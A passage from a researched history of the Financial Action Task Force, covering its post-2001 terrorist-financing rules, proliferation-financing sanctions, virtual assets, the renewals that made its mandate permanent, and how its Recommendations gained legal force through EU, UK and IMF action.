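| VII | Make sure the sender's name, address and account number travel with a wire transfer | 16 |
| VIII | Ensure that terrorists cannot misuse non-profit organisations | 8 |
| IX | Detect cash that people carry across borders | 32 |

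Most of this wording is firm, unlike much of the 1990 text. Special Recommendation IV covers cases in which a bank has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a link to terrorism, a test that the FATF did not apply to money laundering until 2003. Special Recommendation VI covers informal networks such as hawala, in which a customer hands cash to a broker in one city and the broker's partner pays out the same amount in another. By adopting it, members accepted licensing or registration for anyone who transmits money, although a working group had rejected a broader version of the idea in 1992.

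Special Recommendation I linked the new text to obligations that governments already had or were about to take on. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Terrorist financing*, the recommendation covered the 1999 convention and five Security Council resolutions. Some of the resolutions require governments to freeze the assets of people listed by the United Nations, such as members of al-Qaeda, while Resolution 1373 lets each government decide whom to name.

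Freezing works differently from the rest of the standard. A bank checks its customers against a list and blocks the account of anyone on it, without waiting for a court to convict them. Governments can therefore act within hours, but they can also freeze an innocent person's savings. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, because he had not had a proper chance to answer the case against him.

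### The deadlines

In 1990 the FATF had set no dates for carrying out the Forty Recommendations. This time it told members to assess themselves by 31 December 2001 and to commit to compliance by June 2002. It promised banks guidance on terrorists' methods by February 2002. In June it would start to identify countries without adequate measures and discuss counter-measures against them.

Eight months is very little time for a parliament to create a new crime, a freezing power and a licensing system. Countries outside the group also had to wait until the end of March 2002 for the FATF's guidance on how to assess compliance, as Money Laundering Bulletin noted.

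Governments acted quickly on the UN texts. About a year after the attacks, 45 countries had ratified the convention and 175 had reported to the Security Council on how they were carrying out Resolution 1373, according to a G7 report in the archive of the G7 Research Group. The FATF was only partly responsible, since the resolution was binding and the attacks had frightened governments everywhere. It also made little use of its threat of counter-measures, and in 2002 it agreed to pause naming further countries.

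### Small sums, often lawful

Terrorist financing may reverse the process of money laundering by using legal money, such as a salary or a donation, to fund a future crime. A bank that looks for criminal proceeds will not find any in such cases.

The amounts can also be very small. The FATF cites an estimate of $500,000 for the attacks of 11 September, which the cocaine dealer in the restaurant example would bank in ten weeks. Divided among the 19 hijackers, it comes to about $26,000 each, close to what a foreign student might spend. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found that the hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names. No bank reported them as suspicious before the attacks, and the Commission's staff did not blame the banks, because the transactions looked ordinary. According to the British government's official account, the bombers who attacked London in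 July 2005 spent less than £8,000 and appear to have raised the money themselves.

Suspicious transaction reports and customer identification help little in such cases. A student who receives a few thousand dollars from abroad gives a bank clerk no reason for suspicion, and checking his passport only confirms his identity.

The rules are a poor way to discover a small cell that nobody suspects, but they work better once investigators have a suspect's name. Investigators can then freeze the suspect's account, and the sender's details on a wire transfer may lead them to an accomplice. The rules also work better against large armed groups that get some of their money from smuggling, extortion and kidnapping, because that money comes from crime.

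For the same reason, the amount of money governments froze is a poor measure of the attacks this prevented. The $20 million frozen by 12 October 2001 would have paid for forty plots on the scale of 11 September, but nobody knew how much of it, if any, terrorists had meant to spend on attacks.

### Cash couriers and the merger of 2012

Stricter checks on transfers gave terrorists a reason to carry cash instead. In October 2004 the FATF adopted Special Recommendation IX. Under it, travellers must either declare cash above a set amount, which can be no higher than $15,000 or €15,000, or answer truthfully when customs officers ask about it. Officers should be able to hold the cash if they suspect a link to terrorist financing or money laundering, or if the traveller has lied.

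Concern about terrorism led members to adopt a firm rule on cash at borders, which concern about the drug trade alone had not done. The rule also applies to drug money.

The FATF now had two sets of standards, the Forty Recommendations and the Special Recommendations. In the round of evaluations that began in 2004, examiners rated each country on all 49 recommendations, several of which overlapped. Both sets, for instance, required banks to report suspicions. In February 2012 the FATF merged them and kept the total at forty, as it had in 1996. It added terrorist financing to the general rules on matters such as customer identification and reporting. Only the offence of terrorist financing, the freezing of assets and the protection of non-profit organisations kept separate recommendations.

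Starting with a separate text was sensible because it let members agree on eight short rules in 2001 without reopening the forty existing ones. They then had a decade to write interpretative notes and learn from evaluations before combining the two sets. Keeping them separate caused some duplication, mostly for examiners and the governments that had to answer their questions.

### The harm to charities

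In Special Recommendation VIII the FATF called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" and told countries to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them, which no government can guarantee. Some charities had moved money for terrorists, but the FATF offered no evidence in its announcement that charities in general were a special risk. The wording also covered everything from an aid agency in a war zone to a village football club.

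Some governments welcomed an international reason to control organisations that criticised them. In later evaluations, examiners gave only a handful of countries the top rating on this recommendation, including Egypt and Tunisia, both then under authoritarian rule. A government that tightly controlled all its charities could easily appear to have solved the problem.

Banks harmed charities in a different way. A bank earns little from an aid group that sends $20,000 to Syria and risks a large fine if the money reaches the wrong people, so it may delay the transfer or close the account. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profits, found that about two thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks. The FATF was only partly responsible, because American sanctions law also made banks cautious.

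The FATF removed the words "particularly vulnerable" in June 2016. It told countries to identify which non-profits were at risk and to apply measures in proportion to that risk. Even so, in December 2020 Turkey, which had recently received a critical evaluation, passed a law that let the interior minister suspend association officials facing prosecution for terrorist financing, although the law's title referred only to financing weapons of mass destruction. In late 2023 the FATF revised the recommendation again and stressed that countries should not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate charitable work.

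The corrections have continued. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (October 2025) asked countries not to hold up earthquake relief when they applied extra checks to Myanmar. In June 2026 the FATF amended Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorist assets, so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. The amendment added an exemption that the Security Council had first adopted in December 2022.

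The members had adopted the phrase about charities at a two-day meeting and took almost fifteen years to withdraw it. Haste probably contributed to the wording, as did the absence of charities from the meeting. International Information Programs lists Europol, Interpol, the European Central Bank and the World Bank among the organisations at the October 2001 plenary, but no charities. Even one large aid agency could have warned the delegates how banks and governments would read the text.

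### The slower path to proliferation financing

The rule on proliferation financing also built on Security Council sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council ordered all states to freeze the assets of people and companies it listed for supporting the country's weapons programmes. In December it imposed similar sanctions on Iran.

These orders were already binding, but banks needed to know how to follow them. In June 2007 the FATF published non-binding guidance on the financial parts of the resolutions, and in 2008 it published a study of how proliferators raised and moved money. In April 2008 ministers revised the FATF's mandate to let it respond to new threats such as proliferation financing. In its anniversary history, the FATF dates the expansion of its mandate to 2012. The difference depends mostly on what counts as an expansion, since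 members agreed to work on proliferation financing in 2008 but had no rule on it until 2012.

FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes how the FATF considered going further than it did and, in a 2010 status report, set out policy options on legal systems, information sharing, preventive measures, and investigation and prosecution.

Recommendation 7, adopted in February 2012, is much narrower than that list of options. Countries should apply targeted financial sanctions by freezing the assets of people and entities named under the Security Council's resolutions and preventing anyone from making funds available to them. Countries do not have to make proliferation financing a separate crime, although they must do so for terrorist financing. The duty to report suspicious transactions does not cover proliferation financing either.

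### Why members agreed only to UN sanctions

The need for consensus probably explains most of why Recommendation 7 covers only UN sanctions. Russia and China, both FATF members by 2012, had already had the chance to veto any resolution behind Recommendation 7 in the Security Council. The United States and the European Union also had their own sanctions against Iran, but other members had not accepted these and would not have wanted the FATF to enforce them. All members could accept the UN lists because the resolutions already bound every member. Disagreement over other sanctions continues. When the FATF examined evasion of national sanctions in 2025, it said it was not endorsing those sanctions.

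Governments also had no common definition of proliferation financing. The FATF's 2010 working definition covered making, brokering, shipping and storing weapons, and it included dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A bank that handles a payment for vacuum pumps usually can't tell whether the buyer runs a food factory or a uranium plant, but it can check the buyer's name against a sanctions list.

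Lists are also easy to evade. If a listed North Korean trading company sets up a shell company abroad, the new company's name will not match any name on the list. To find the connection, the bank has to look for the person behind the customer, as it would with the cocaine dealer. Recommendation 7 therefore depends heavily on how well a country applies the older rules on beneficial owners.

In October 2020 the FATF amended Recommendations 1 and 2 to require more than list-checking. Countries, banks and other covered businesses must now identify and assess their proliferation financing risks and take steps to reduce them. But the FATF still defines the risk "strictly and only" as the chance that someone will breach, evade or fail to carry out the sanctions in Recommendation 7. A payment for missile parts falls outside this definition if no listed person is behind the deal.

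### Sanctions evasion and the return of UN sanctions on Iran

Compliance has been poor, even against this narrow standard. By April 2025 examiners had assessed 194 jurisdictions on Recommendation 7. The FATF found that only 26 complied fully, while 89 complied partially or not at all. It judged 16 per cent of jurisdictions to be highly or substantially effective in applying the sanctions. The share was 45 per cent among FATF members but 10 per cent among countries that belonged only to a regional body.

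The FATF identified North Korea as the most serious threat. It found that sanctions evaders use intermediaries, hide who owns companies, move money through virtual assets and exploit shipping. North Korea also earns money from IT workers abroad, and in February 2025 it stole $1.5 billion from ByBit, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is 3,000 times the estimated cost of carrying out the attacks of 11 September. Because the money was stolen, it is also criminal proceeds, so the ordinary rules against laundering apply to it. In this respect, those rules suit theft by a state better than the financing of a small terrorist cell.

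The FATF recommended adding an official definition of proliferation financing to its glossary within five years. By then it had required countries to act against the problem for thirteen years. The delay causes practical problems, since a government may be unable to help with a foreign investigation if its own law does not cover the same conduct.

Recommendation 7 also depends on the Security Council for evidence. A UN panel of experts used to investigate how North Korea evaded sanctions, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. In October 2025, the FATF complained that countries now found it harder to get reliable information for their risk assessments. The FATF has called for counter-measures against North Korea since 2011, including closing North Korean banks' branches abroad, but the country's links to the financial system have grown.

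The scope of Recommendation 7 can change without a decision by the FATF, as it did for Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council replaced its earlier resolutions on Iran with narrower restrictions, and the remaining asset freezes lapsed in October 2023. Iran's finance minister, Ehsan Khandouzi, asked the FATF to remove Iran from Recommendation 7, according to Iran Daily's *Iran calls for its removal from FATF recommendations*. In June 2025, the FATF still listed Iran as outside UN proliferation sanctions.

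On 27 September 2025 the old resolutions came back into effect through a procedure in the 2015 arrangement. Recommendation 7 applies to all current Security Council sanctions on proliferation, so it immediately covered Iran again. A month later, the FATF explained in its *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* that its documents needed only "minor reference updates".

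This saved the members a difficult negotiation but did not settle the underlying dispute. Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as legally void, so examiners may have to assess China against resolutions its government does not recognise. Foreign Policy's *Could the Financial Action Task Force Save UN Sanctions?* (2025) raised the possibility that the FATF, as a more technical body, could fill the gap left by a paralysed Security Council. It could do so only in part, because it cannot add names to the UN lists. It can call for counter-measures against a whole country, and in October 2026 it was still doing so for Iran and North Korea, according to Newsroom America.

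### Virtual assets

In October 2018 the FATF extended Recommendation 15, its existing rule on new technologies, to virtual assets, such as bitcoin, and to the businesses that exchange, transfer or hold them for customers. It needed no new mandate, because the crimes were familiar and only the means of payment was new. Under an interpretative note added in June 2019, countries should license or register these businesses, supervise them and make them identify their customers. Under the Travel Rule, which derives from Special Recommendation VII, information about the sender and the recipient must accompany a transfer. FATF (2026) reported that 83 per cent of the jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed Travel Rule laws, but almost half of those had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under them. Governments have found it even harder to regulate decentralised finance, in which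 software carries out transactions and it may be unclear who is in charge. Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 reported that their measures covered such arrangements, and only two had licensed or registered any.

### The case against a growing mission

The FATF has kept adding to its work. In February 2026 it approved papers on cyber-enabled fraud, offshore virtual asset businesses and stablecoins (virtual assets designed to hold a steady value). In June it approved reports on underground banking and terrorists' use of social media, and began updating its work on casinos and gambling.

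Critics can object that the FATF takes on new subjects before it has shown that its older rules work. It has never had a sound estimate of how much laundering it prevents, and it knows even less about how many attacks its terrorist financing rules have stopped. Each addition gives examiners another topic to cover and governments another law to write. A small island with no arms industry must still assess its proliferation financing risk, though it probably had no seat at the plenary that imposed this requirement. The gap between 45 and 10 per cent in effectiveness suggests that poorer countries are struggling to keep up, although some may see little reason to try.

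The best defence of the FATF's wider remit is that one set of controls can serve several purposes. A bank that identifies the person behind a shell company may find a drug dealer, a corrupt official or a North Korean buyer. Criminals also move to whatever channel has the weakest rules, so the FATF would soon have become less useful if it had ignored virtual assets.

This defence works well for fraud, which produces criminal proceeds and has been on the list of required predicate offences since 2003. It is weaker for terrorist financing, where the money is often lawful, and for proliferation financing, where much of the work is enforcing Security Council decisions. The FATF limited the problem with proliferation financing by keeping Recommendation 7 narrow. It did not take the same care with charities in 2001, and this harmed people who had nothing to do with terrorism.

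New subjects are also hard for the FATF to drop, and it has kept all of its main ones. Terrorist financing gave governments a strong reason to renew the FATF's mandate when it next expired.

| | Terrorist financing | Proliferation financing | Virtual assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran in late 2006 | Criminal use of a new means of payment |
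| Time taken | Seven weeks to the first eight rules | Five years and four months to Recommendation 7, then more than eight years to the duty to assess risk | Eight months from the amendment to the detailed note |
| Legal basis outside the FATF | 1999 convention and Security Council resolutions, especially 1373 | Security Council resolutions on North Korea and Iran | No dedicated treaty or resolution |
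| Scope | Criminal law, freezing, reporting, money transfers, non-profits and cash | Sanctions on UN-listed persons and entities, and the risk of breaching them | Most rules for banks, applied to virtual asset businesses |

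## Renewing the mandate until it became permanent

Until April 2019 the FATF always had a closing date. Governments postponed it six times and then abolished it.

| Decision | New term | Main case for continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1990 | A second year | Members had only begun to carry out the Forty Recommendations |
| June 1991 | Five years, with a review after three | Evaluating members and approaching other countries |
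| 1994 | To 1999 | First round of evaluations unfinished |
| April 1998 | To 2004 | Building a worldwide network |
| May 2004 | To December 2012 | Terrorist financing, stability and continuity |
| 2012 | To 2020 | A new standard to put into effect |
| April 2019 | No end date | Threats that ministers regarded as lasting |

### From one year to five

The Financial Action Task Force had finished its assignment by the time the G7 leaders met in Houston in July 1990. The leaders gave it another year, although they could have left the Forty Recommendations to individual governments or handed them to an existing organisation such as the OECD.

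In June 1991 the responsible ministers of all the group's members agreed that it should continue, so the G7 leaders no longer made that decision alone. The leaders welcomed the group's progress at their London summit a month later and were to receive its next report.

The FATF's 1991 report gave the length of this new term as five years, with a review after three. A year later, the FATF wrote that ministers had agreed to continue for "at least the next three years". The two descriptions are compatible because the review could have ended the work in 1994, so members had committed to only three of the five planned years. They held the review that year and replaced the remaining two years with a new term to 1999.

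Besides evaluating one another, the members planned to coordinate their approaches to other countries, keep studying laundering methods and make it easier for investigators to cooperate day to day. These tasks were all open-ended. Only two years after the group first met, Zagaris (1991) thought, in *Financial Action Task Force Report Provides Additional Momentum*, that the group was institutionalising its work and fast becoming the most important intergovernmental organisation in its field.

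At the time of the 1994 review, the first round of mutual evaluations still had a year to run. If ministers had closed the FATF then, only some governments would have been evaluated.

### The plan of 1998

In 1998 the FATF still called itself "not a permanent international organisation". That March it finished a review of its future and asked ministers for five more years, from 1999 to 2004. Its report to them appears in USINFO's *Ministerial Meeting Statement on Money Laundering* (1998).

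The FATF wanted to spread its standard to every continent, get its members to comply fully with the 1996 Recommendations and study money laundering trends more thoroughly. It planned a simplified third round of evaluations from 2001. It also suggested that it might revise the Recommendations again in 2003 or 2004, and perhaps reconsider the ones that only asked countries to think about a measure.

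The obvious alternative to renewing the mandate was to give the work to another body. The FATF argued that its success showed "there is no alternative international organisation, body or group" with the right mix of expertise. Its success did not show that, and the FATF did not name any other candidates or compare itself with them. The claim was still plausible, because the IMF and the Basel Committee had much the same gaps as in 1989. But much of the FATF's advantage came from having done the job for nine years, and each new term would add to that advantage.

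Ministers approved the plan on 28 April 1998, during the annual OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. Under the plan, the FATF was supposed to "ideally have achieved its objective" of promoting a worldwide network by the beginning of 2005, and it promised to assess its achievements before then. It did not say how many countries or regional bodies would count as success, or whether it would close if it succeeded.

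### Eight years at a time

The term was due to end in August 2004. In the week of the decision, the FATF still said in a notice that it would "only continue to exist if its member governments agree that it is necessary" (quoted in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Under Review*, 2004).

On 14 May 2004, FATF's 33 members extended its mandate to December 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2005) called the eight-year term unprecedented. FATF (2004) justified it by the need for "stability and continuity" and by the addition of terrorist financing, which it described as an entirely new area of work.

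In May 2004 the worldwide network included five regional bodies, and governments founded two more before the end of the year. The FATF had largely reached the goal it had set for 2005, and this progress earned it its longest mandate so far.

The FATF had missed another target, which was to start the third round of evaluations in 2001. In May 2004 it was still considering how and when to conduct the round. The attacks of 11 September and the 2003 revision largely explain the delay.

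Ministers had a more serious alternative in 2004 than in 1998. They could have left the FATF to write rules and handed all the evaluations to the IMF and the World Bank. Both had far more staff than the FATF and had just completed a trial of assessing countries against its standard. But the FATF wanted to make the arrangement with the two institutions permanent while continuing to evaluate its own members. This kept the peer pressure among governments, which IMF economists could not have applied.

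To offset the mandate's longer term, the FATF said there "could be a mid-term review". Ministers revised the mandate nearly halfway through, when they took up proliferation financing in 2008.

Ministers met again in 2012 and extended the FATF's mandate to 2020. The plenary had adopted a new standard that February, so the FATF was about to start evaluating every member against it. Ministers did not meet again for seven years, during which the plenary rewrote its rule on charities and extended the standard to virtual assets.

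### Removing the date

The FATF began to reconsider its temporary status in 2016–17, when it looked for ways to strengthen its "institutional basis" with the support of the G20, a group of large economies. It continued this review the following year. One option was to become a legal person, an organisation that can sign contracts and employ people in its own name. G20 governments welcomed the idea in 2017, but the FATF did not adopt it.

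Ministers met in Washington on 12 April 2019. The FATF's American President, Marshall Billingslea, told them that a review of their priorities was "long overdue", according to the prepared text of the speech (FATF, 2019). Billingslea argued that it made sense to drop the FATF's fixed term because it had turned from a temporary forum into a continuing commitment.

The ministers made the mandate permanent because money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing were "enduring concerns" and fighting them required a sustained political commitment, according to the announcement by FATF (2019). That had been just as true in 1989, but by 2019 the governments had 30 years of experience with the group and knew roughly what they were agreeing to.

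The decision was unanimous, according to FATF's *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019). Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, called the result a "permanent mandate". The official term, "open-ended", is more accurate because ministers can still change or end the mandate.

### A rotating president and a small secretariat

Renewal was easy partly because the FATF had very little of its own to maintain. In June 1991 the presidency passed from France to Switzerland, and from then until 2020 it changed hands every year. A Steering Group that included the previous and next presidents and the chairs of the working groups advised the president, so some of what the FATF had learned carried over each year.

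Rotating the presidency spread the work and the prestige. In 2004 the members agreed that presidents should ideally come from countries that had not yet had a turn, but allowed repeats. France, the first to hold the post, took it again that July. Rotation also meant that each president had only about three plenaries in which to get anything done.

In 1991 both the OECD and the United Nations drug programme offered to house a secretariat for the FATF. The FATF chose the OECD, probably because all OECD countries were FATF members and the group already met in Paris. The UN programme answered to many more governments and dealt only with drugs, while the FATF was starting to look at other crimes.

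The FATF planned to spend 2 million to 4 million French francs a year, or about €300,000 to €600,000 at the rate France used when it later adopted the euro. The secretariat began with three people. Members' own officials did most of the work, so that labour never appeared in the FATF's budget. About 150 experts took part in 1991–92.

By June 2019 the secretariat had 39 staff, 26 of them policy analysts. Its budget rose from €6.2 million in 2018 to €9.2 million in 2019, when about two thirds of it went on staff. Even adjusted for inflation, the 2019 budget was ten to twenty times the original plan. The OECD charged €515,400 for overheads, less than 6 per cent of the budget. That is cheap, because the organisation would otherwise need its own payroll and personnel departments.

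The secretariat has continued to grow. It had 71 staff, including secondees (officials on loan from other employers), according to AML Intelligence's 2023 trade press article *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. The 2019 count may have left secondees out, so the increase could be smaller than it looks. A budget of €12.9 million comes to roughly €350,000 a year for the average member country, and few finance ministers would close an organisation to save that amount.

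### The terms of the 2019 mandate

Ministers set out the FATF's current arrangements in the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019). It opens by stating that the "Ministers of its Member jurisdictions" established the FATF in 1989, although most of the 2019 members played no part in founding it.

The plenary decides by consensus, but the mandate does not define consensus or provide for a vote if members cannot agree. It also has no procedure for suspending a member. The plenary suspended Russia over Russia's objections, so in practice consensus does not require the agreement of the country concerned.

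The plenary adopts the standards, approves the budget and admits members. Members can also agree on new tasks within the mandate if the FATF has something particular to add and does not duplicate existing work. Because the members themselves judge whether a new task meets this condition, it is a weak limit on growth.

The FATF president serves a single two-year term. Ministers lengthened the term mainly to make the FATF more visible. The plenary appoints the president and vice-president in alternate years, so when one is new, the other normally has a year's experience. The president owes a duty "entirely to the FATF" rather than to a home government. The president also directs the secretariat, so the FATF has no independent chief executive like the head of the IMF.

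Members previously funded the FATF according to an OECD scale based largely on the size of their economies. The 2019 formula combines such a scale with the same base fee for every member country.

If 40 countries share a budget of €10 million and base fees make up 30 per cent of it, each country first pays €75,000, and they divide the remaining €7 million by economic size. A country with 0.1 per cent of the group's combined economy pays another €7,000, for a total of €82,000, compared with €10,000 if size alone determined the payments. A country with 20 per cent pays €1.475 million instead of €2 million. A base fee shifts some of the cost from large members to small ones, but it also makes the budget less dependent on a few large governments.

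Collecting contributions had caused some trouble before. In 2004 the members asked for the plenary to be told about countries in arrears, and in 2019 ministers promised that everyone would contribute "fully and fairly".

Member countries commit to carrying out the Recommendations in full, undergoing mutual evaluations and letting the FATF publish the results, but ministers stated in the mandate that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". A government that breaks its commitments may face pressure from the other members, but they can't sue it for breaching the mandate. The mandate also doesn't give a government a legal right to a seat or a fair evaluation. The clause also meant that ministers didn't have to wait for countries to ratify the mandate.

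From 2022, ministers were to meet every two years to set priorities and review the mandate "as necessary". Billingslea had proposed meetings every four years in his prepared speech, so either the ministers wanted closer involvement or the speech followed an earlier draft.

### Ministers' meetings since 2022

Ministers have kept to the schedule. They first met under it in April 2022 and endorsed priorities for the next two years, including recovering criminal assets and finding out who really owns companies.

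FATF ministers met again in Washington on 18 April 2024 and conceded that gaps remained in how effectively countries applied the standard, according to FATF's *Ministerial Declarations*. Their *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024) gave priority to "more focused, risk-based and timely mutual evaluations".

The third meeting was on 17 April 2026, alongside the IMF and World Bank spring meetings. FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) puts its main new emphasis on fraud, including organised scam centres and criminals' use of artificial intelligence. Ministers also backed the risk-based approach, under which governments and banks put most of their effort where the danger is greatest. They announced no change to the mandate and will meet next in 2028.

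Officials settle most of this beforehand. In February 2026 the FATF plenary agreed on priorities for the next two years and sent them to ministers for endorsement. The European Union's governments approved the declaration in writing between 7 and 9 April, a week before the meeting. The Council of the European Union's notice of that decision, *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026), calls the declaration a "non-binding instrument". In June, Giles Thomson, the incoming president, presented his objectives to the plenary: fighting fraud, applying the risk-based approach and sharing information. The first two repeat the ministers' main themes.

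### What the expiry dates did

The first expiry date made it easier for governments to join the FATF. Later ones made the FATF review its work periodically, with some results. In 2004 its members suggested combining the Forty Recommendations with the rules on terrorist financing, and the FATF did so in 2012, the last year of that term. The expiry dates also obliged ministers to pay attention, but as the terms grew longer, ministers had less reason to meet. Under an eight-year term, they went seven years without meeting, until 2019, and the present schedule of meetings is a better way to keep their attention.

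From 1994 at the latest, renewing the mandate was a formality that did not really test whether the FATF should exist. The FATF was always evaluating its members or about to start, so there was never a convenient time to end it. The second round of evaluations was under way in 1998, and the third was pending in 2004. A new standard in 2012 required another round, which was still incomplete in 2019.

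The FATF also argued for its own renewal. In 1998 and 2004 it listed the work that remained, as any active organisation could, but it still could not show how much laundering it had prevented. Ministers could have set a test in advance, for example by asking outside auditors to report before 2004 on whether members were confiscating more criminal money. The US Congress had already set a precedent in 1991, when it had its own auditors examine the FATF.

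The FATF's members may have renewed its mandate simply because they thought it was worth keeping. They paid for it, submitted to its examinations and let other countries join, and they probably would not have done so if they considered it useless. But agreeing to another term required so little of them that the renewals are only weak evidence of how much they valued it.

Because the FATF works by consensus, the expiry dates created a risk that a single government could hold up a renewal or demand something in return for its agreement. No member is known to have tried this, and ministers did not mention the risk when they removed the expiry date in 2019. Another eight-year term would have run out at the end of 2028. The United States, China and the other members would now be preparing to negotiate the FATF's survival, with Russia suspended and the Security Council divided over sanctions on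 Iran. Under the open-ended mandate, the FATF continues unless its members agree to close it.

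## Gaining legal force without a treaty

Since April 1994, a British banker who keeps no records of customers' transactions has risked up to two years in prison. This record-keeping rule began as a FATF recommendation that no government had a legal duty to follow. European ministers, national governments, the IMF, the World Bank, the UN Security Council and commercial banks all gave the Recommendations some force, mostly for their own reasons.

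### The European directive of 1991

The twelve members of the European Community turned much of the 1990 text into law within sixteen months. On 10 June 1991 their ministers adopted the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 91/308/EEC* (1991) on money laundering. A directive requires each member state to achieve a result but lets it choose how to do so in national law. If a state fails, the European Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice, as it did with Austria in 1998 over the anonymous passbooks. The FATF could only send letters and missions, issue statements and threaten suspension.

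In the directive's preamble, ministers wrote that Community action should "take particular account" of the FATF's recommendations. The directive required financial institutions to identify customers, keep records, train staff and report suspicions without warning the customer. The FATF counted 15 of its financial recommendations that the directive made enforceable in the member states.

The Community had its own reasons to act. It was removing barriers to the movement of capital, and ministers expected launderers to take advantage. They also worried that governments would protect their own banks with measures that interfered with the single market. The Community's official journal printed the Commission's first proposal on 28 April 1990, nine days after FATF governments began releasing their report. The Commission was an FATF member, so its officials already knew the text. The FATF was lucky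 to finish its rules when the Community's twelve governments needed some and could make them binding on one another.

Jean-Claude Juncker, the finance minister of Luxembourg, signed the directive for the Council. Luxembourg's banks profited from secrecy, but the directive's preamble states that in these cases "banking secrecy must be lifted".

On criminal law, the directive was as cautious as the FATF. It covered the proceeds of drug crimes and let each state decide which other crimes to add. It required states to prohibit laundering but not to make it a crime, because the Community's power over criminal law was doubtful. In a separate statement, the governments promised to pass criminal laws against laundering by the end of 1992.

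European law has followed the FATF's revisions ever since. The European Commission (2004) proposed a new directive to reflect the 2003 Recommendations, and it replaced the 1991 directive the next year. A few years later the Commission reviewed the new directive and found no fundamental shortcomings that required far-reaching changes. It still concluded that the directive would need revision to match the FATF's latest text, according to EUbusiness. By then the FATF largely determined when the European Union rewrote its law, although the EU had earlier influenced the FATF on mandatory reporting.

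### One rule on its way to a British bank

The five-year rule for records shows how a recommendation could become a criminal matter in about four years.

| Text | What it provides | What happens if someone ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FATF Recommendation 14, February 1990 | Financial institutions should keep records for at least five years | The FATF can criticise the government |
| Directive 91/308/EEC, Article 4, June 1991 | Member states must ensure that financial institutions keep records for at least five years | The Commission can take the government to court |
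| Money Laundering Regulations 1993, regulation 12, in force April 1994 | Financial businesses must have procedures for keeping records for at least five years | A court can fine or imprison the people responsible |

The last step was HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Regulations 1993* (1993). The Treasury made them under the European Communities Act 1972, which let ministers carry out Community law without a new act of Parliament. The regulations took effect on 1 April 1994, fifteen months after the directive's deadline.

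If the cousin in the restaurant example banked in Britain, the bank now had to keep details of each cash deposit for five years after it was made. It also had to keep evidence of the cousin's identity, or enough information to obtain that evidence again, for five years after the business relationship ended. A bank without such procedures committed an offence even if none of its customers was a criminal. Its managers could also be guilty if they had agreed to the failure or caused it by neglect. A business could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps to comply.

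The regulations also let courts consider non-binding guidance when deciding whether a bank had complied. This guidance could come from the bank's supervisor or, if there was none, from its trade association. Bankers' associations could therefore influence what the law required in practice.

The financial industry had little reason to resist. The Treasury noted that most banks and building societies already had well-developed procedures, so their costs would be fairly low. It expected extra spending on training, administration and storage space. Most of the businesses it consulted could not give firm figures, but none raised the cost of compliance as a general concern. The regulations had a bigger effect on bureaux de change, which now had to follow the same rules. The FATF's examiners had found them unregulated in 1992.

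The Treasury replaced these regulations more than once but kept the five-year rule. It was in the 2007 regulations and is now in regulation 40 of the current ones, from 2017, according to *ECSH63620*, a page of British government guidance. The European Union had required the rule, and Britain kept it after leaving.

Governments outside the Community had to pass their own laws, with no outside court to enforce a deadline. Other groups of regulators also took up the issue. In October 1992 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together supervisors of stock and futures markets, passed a resolution encouraging its members to act against laundering, according to the World Bank series Public Policy for the Private Sector. The resolution had no more legal force than the FATF's own text, but it reached regulators who did not deal with banks.

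### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank gave the FATF access to countries that it had neither the staff nor the authority to examine. In a November 2001 paper, IMF staff wrote that the FATF "remains in the lead on these issues". Another IMF paper shows that by April 2002 the two institutions planned to agree with the FATF on a single worldwide standard and a common method for assessing countries. The FATF endorsed the assessment method on 11 October 2002, according to BFSB's *IMF Anti Money Laundering Pilot Project* (2002).

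The pilot lasted twelve months and covered 41 jurisdictions. IMF (2004) reports that the IMF carried out 20 assessments, the World Bank six, and the two jointly seven. The FATF and its regional bodies, which started late, did the other eight. Staff from outside the FATF therefore did about four fifths of the assessments against the FATF's rules.

On 24 March 2004 the IMF's Executive Board made such assessments a regular part of its work. Both it and the World Bank's board accepted the FATF's 2003 Recommendations as the standard for the assessments, but neither obliged any country to adopt the Recommendations. Assessments were voluntary, and the IMF published the summaries only with the government's consent.

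The decision still had considerable practical effects. Every routine examination of a country's financial sector would now include its laundering controls, and the IMF then had 184 member countries, while the FATF had 31 member governments. In the two years before the decision, the IMF and the World Bank had also run 85 projects to help 63 countries with laws, supervision and training. That was far more countries than the FATF could have helped through the clearing house it had planned in 1992.

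The IMF could also attach conditions to its loans. When Pakistan borrowed in 2019, its programme included measures to help it leave the FATF's list of countries with serious deficiencies. A government that needs the money can find it hard to refuse a recommendation, even if the recommendation remains voluntary in law.

Endorsement also strengthened the FATF's claim to speak for more than its members. Every IMF member has a representative on the Executive Board, though it often shares that representative with a dozen or more other countries. But a country's votes depend largely on the size of its economy, so the governments that dominated the FATF also had a strong position on the Board.

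The directors disagreed on how far to go. Many wanted IMF staff to stay out of law enforcement because they feared that involvement would damage cooperation with member countries. A majority decided that the IMF and the World Bank should take responsibility for the whole assessment, including whether governments could apply their laws effectively.

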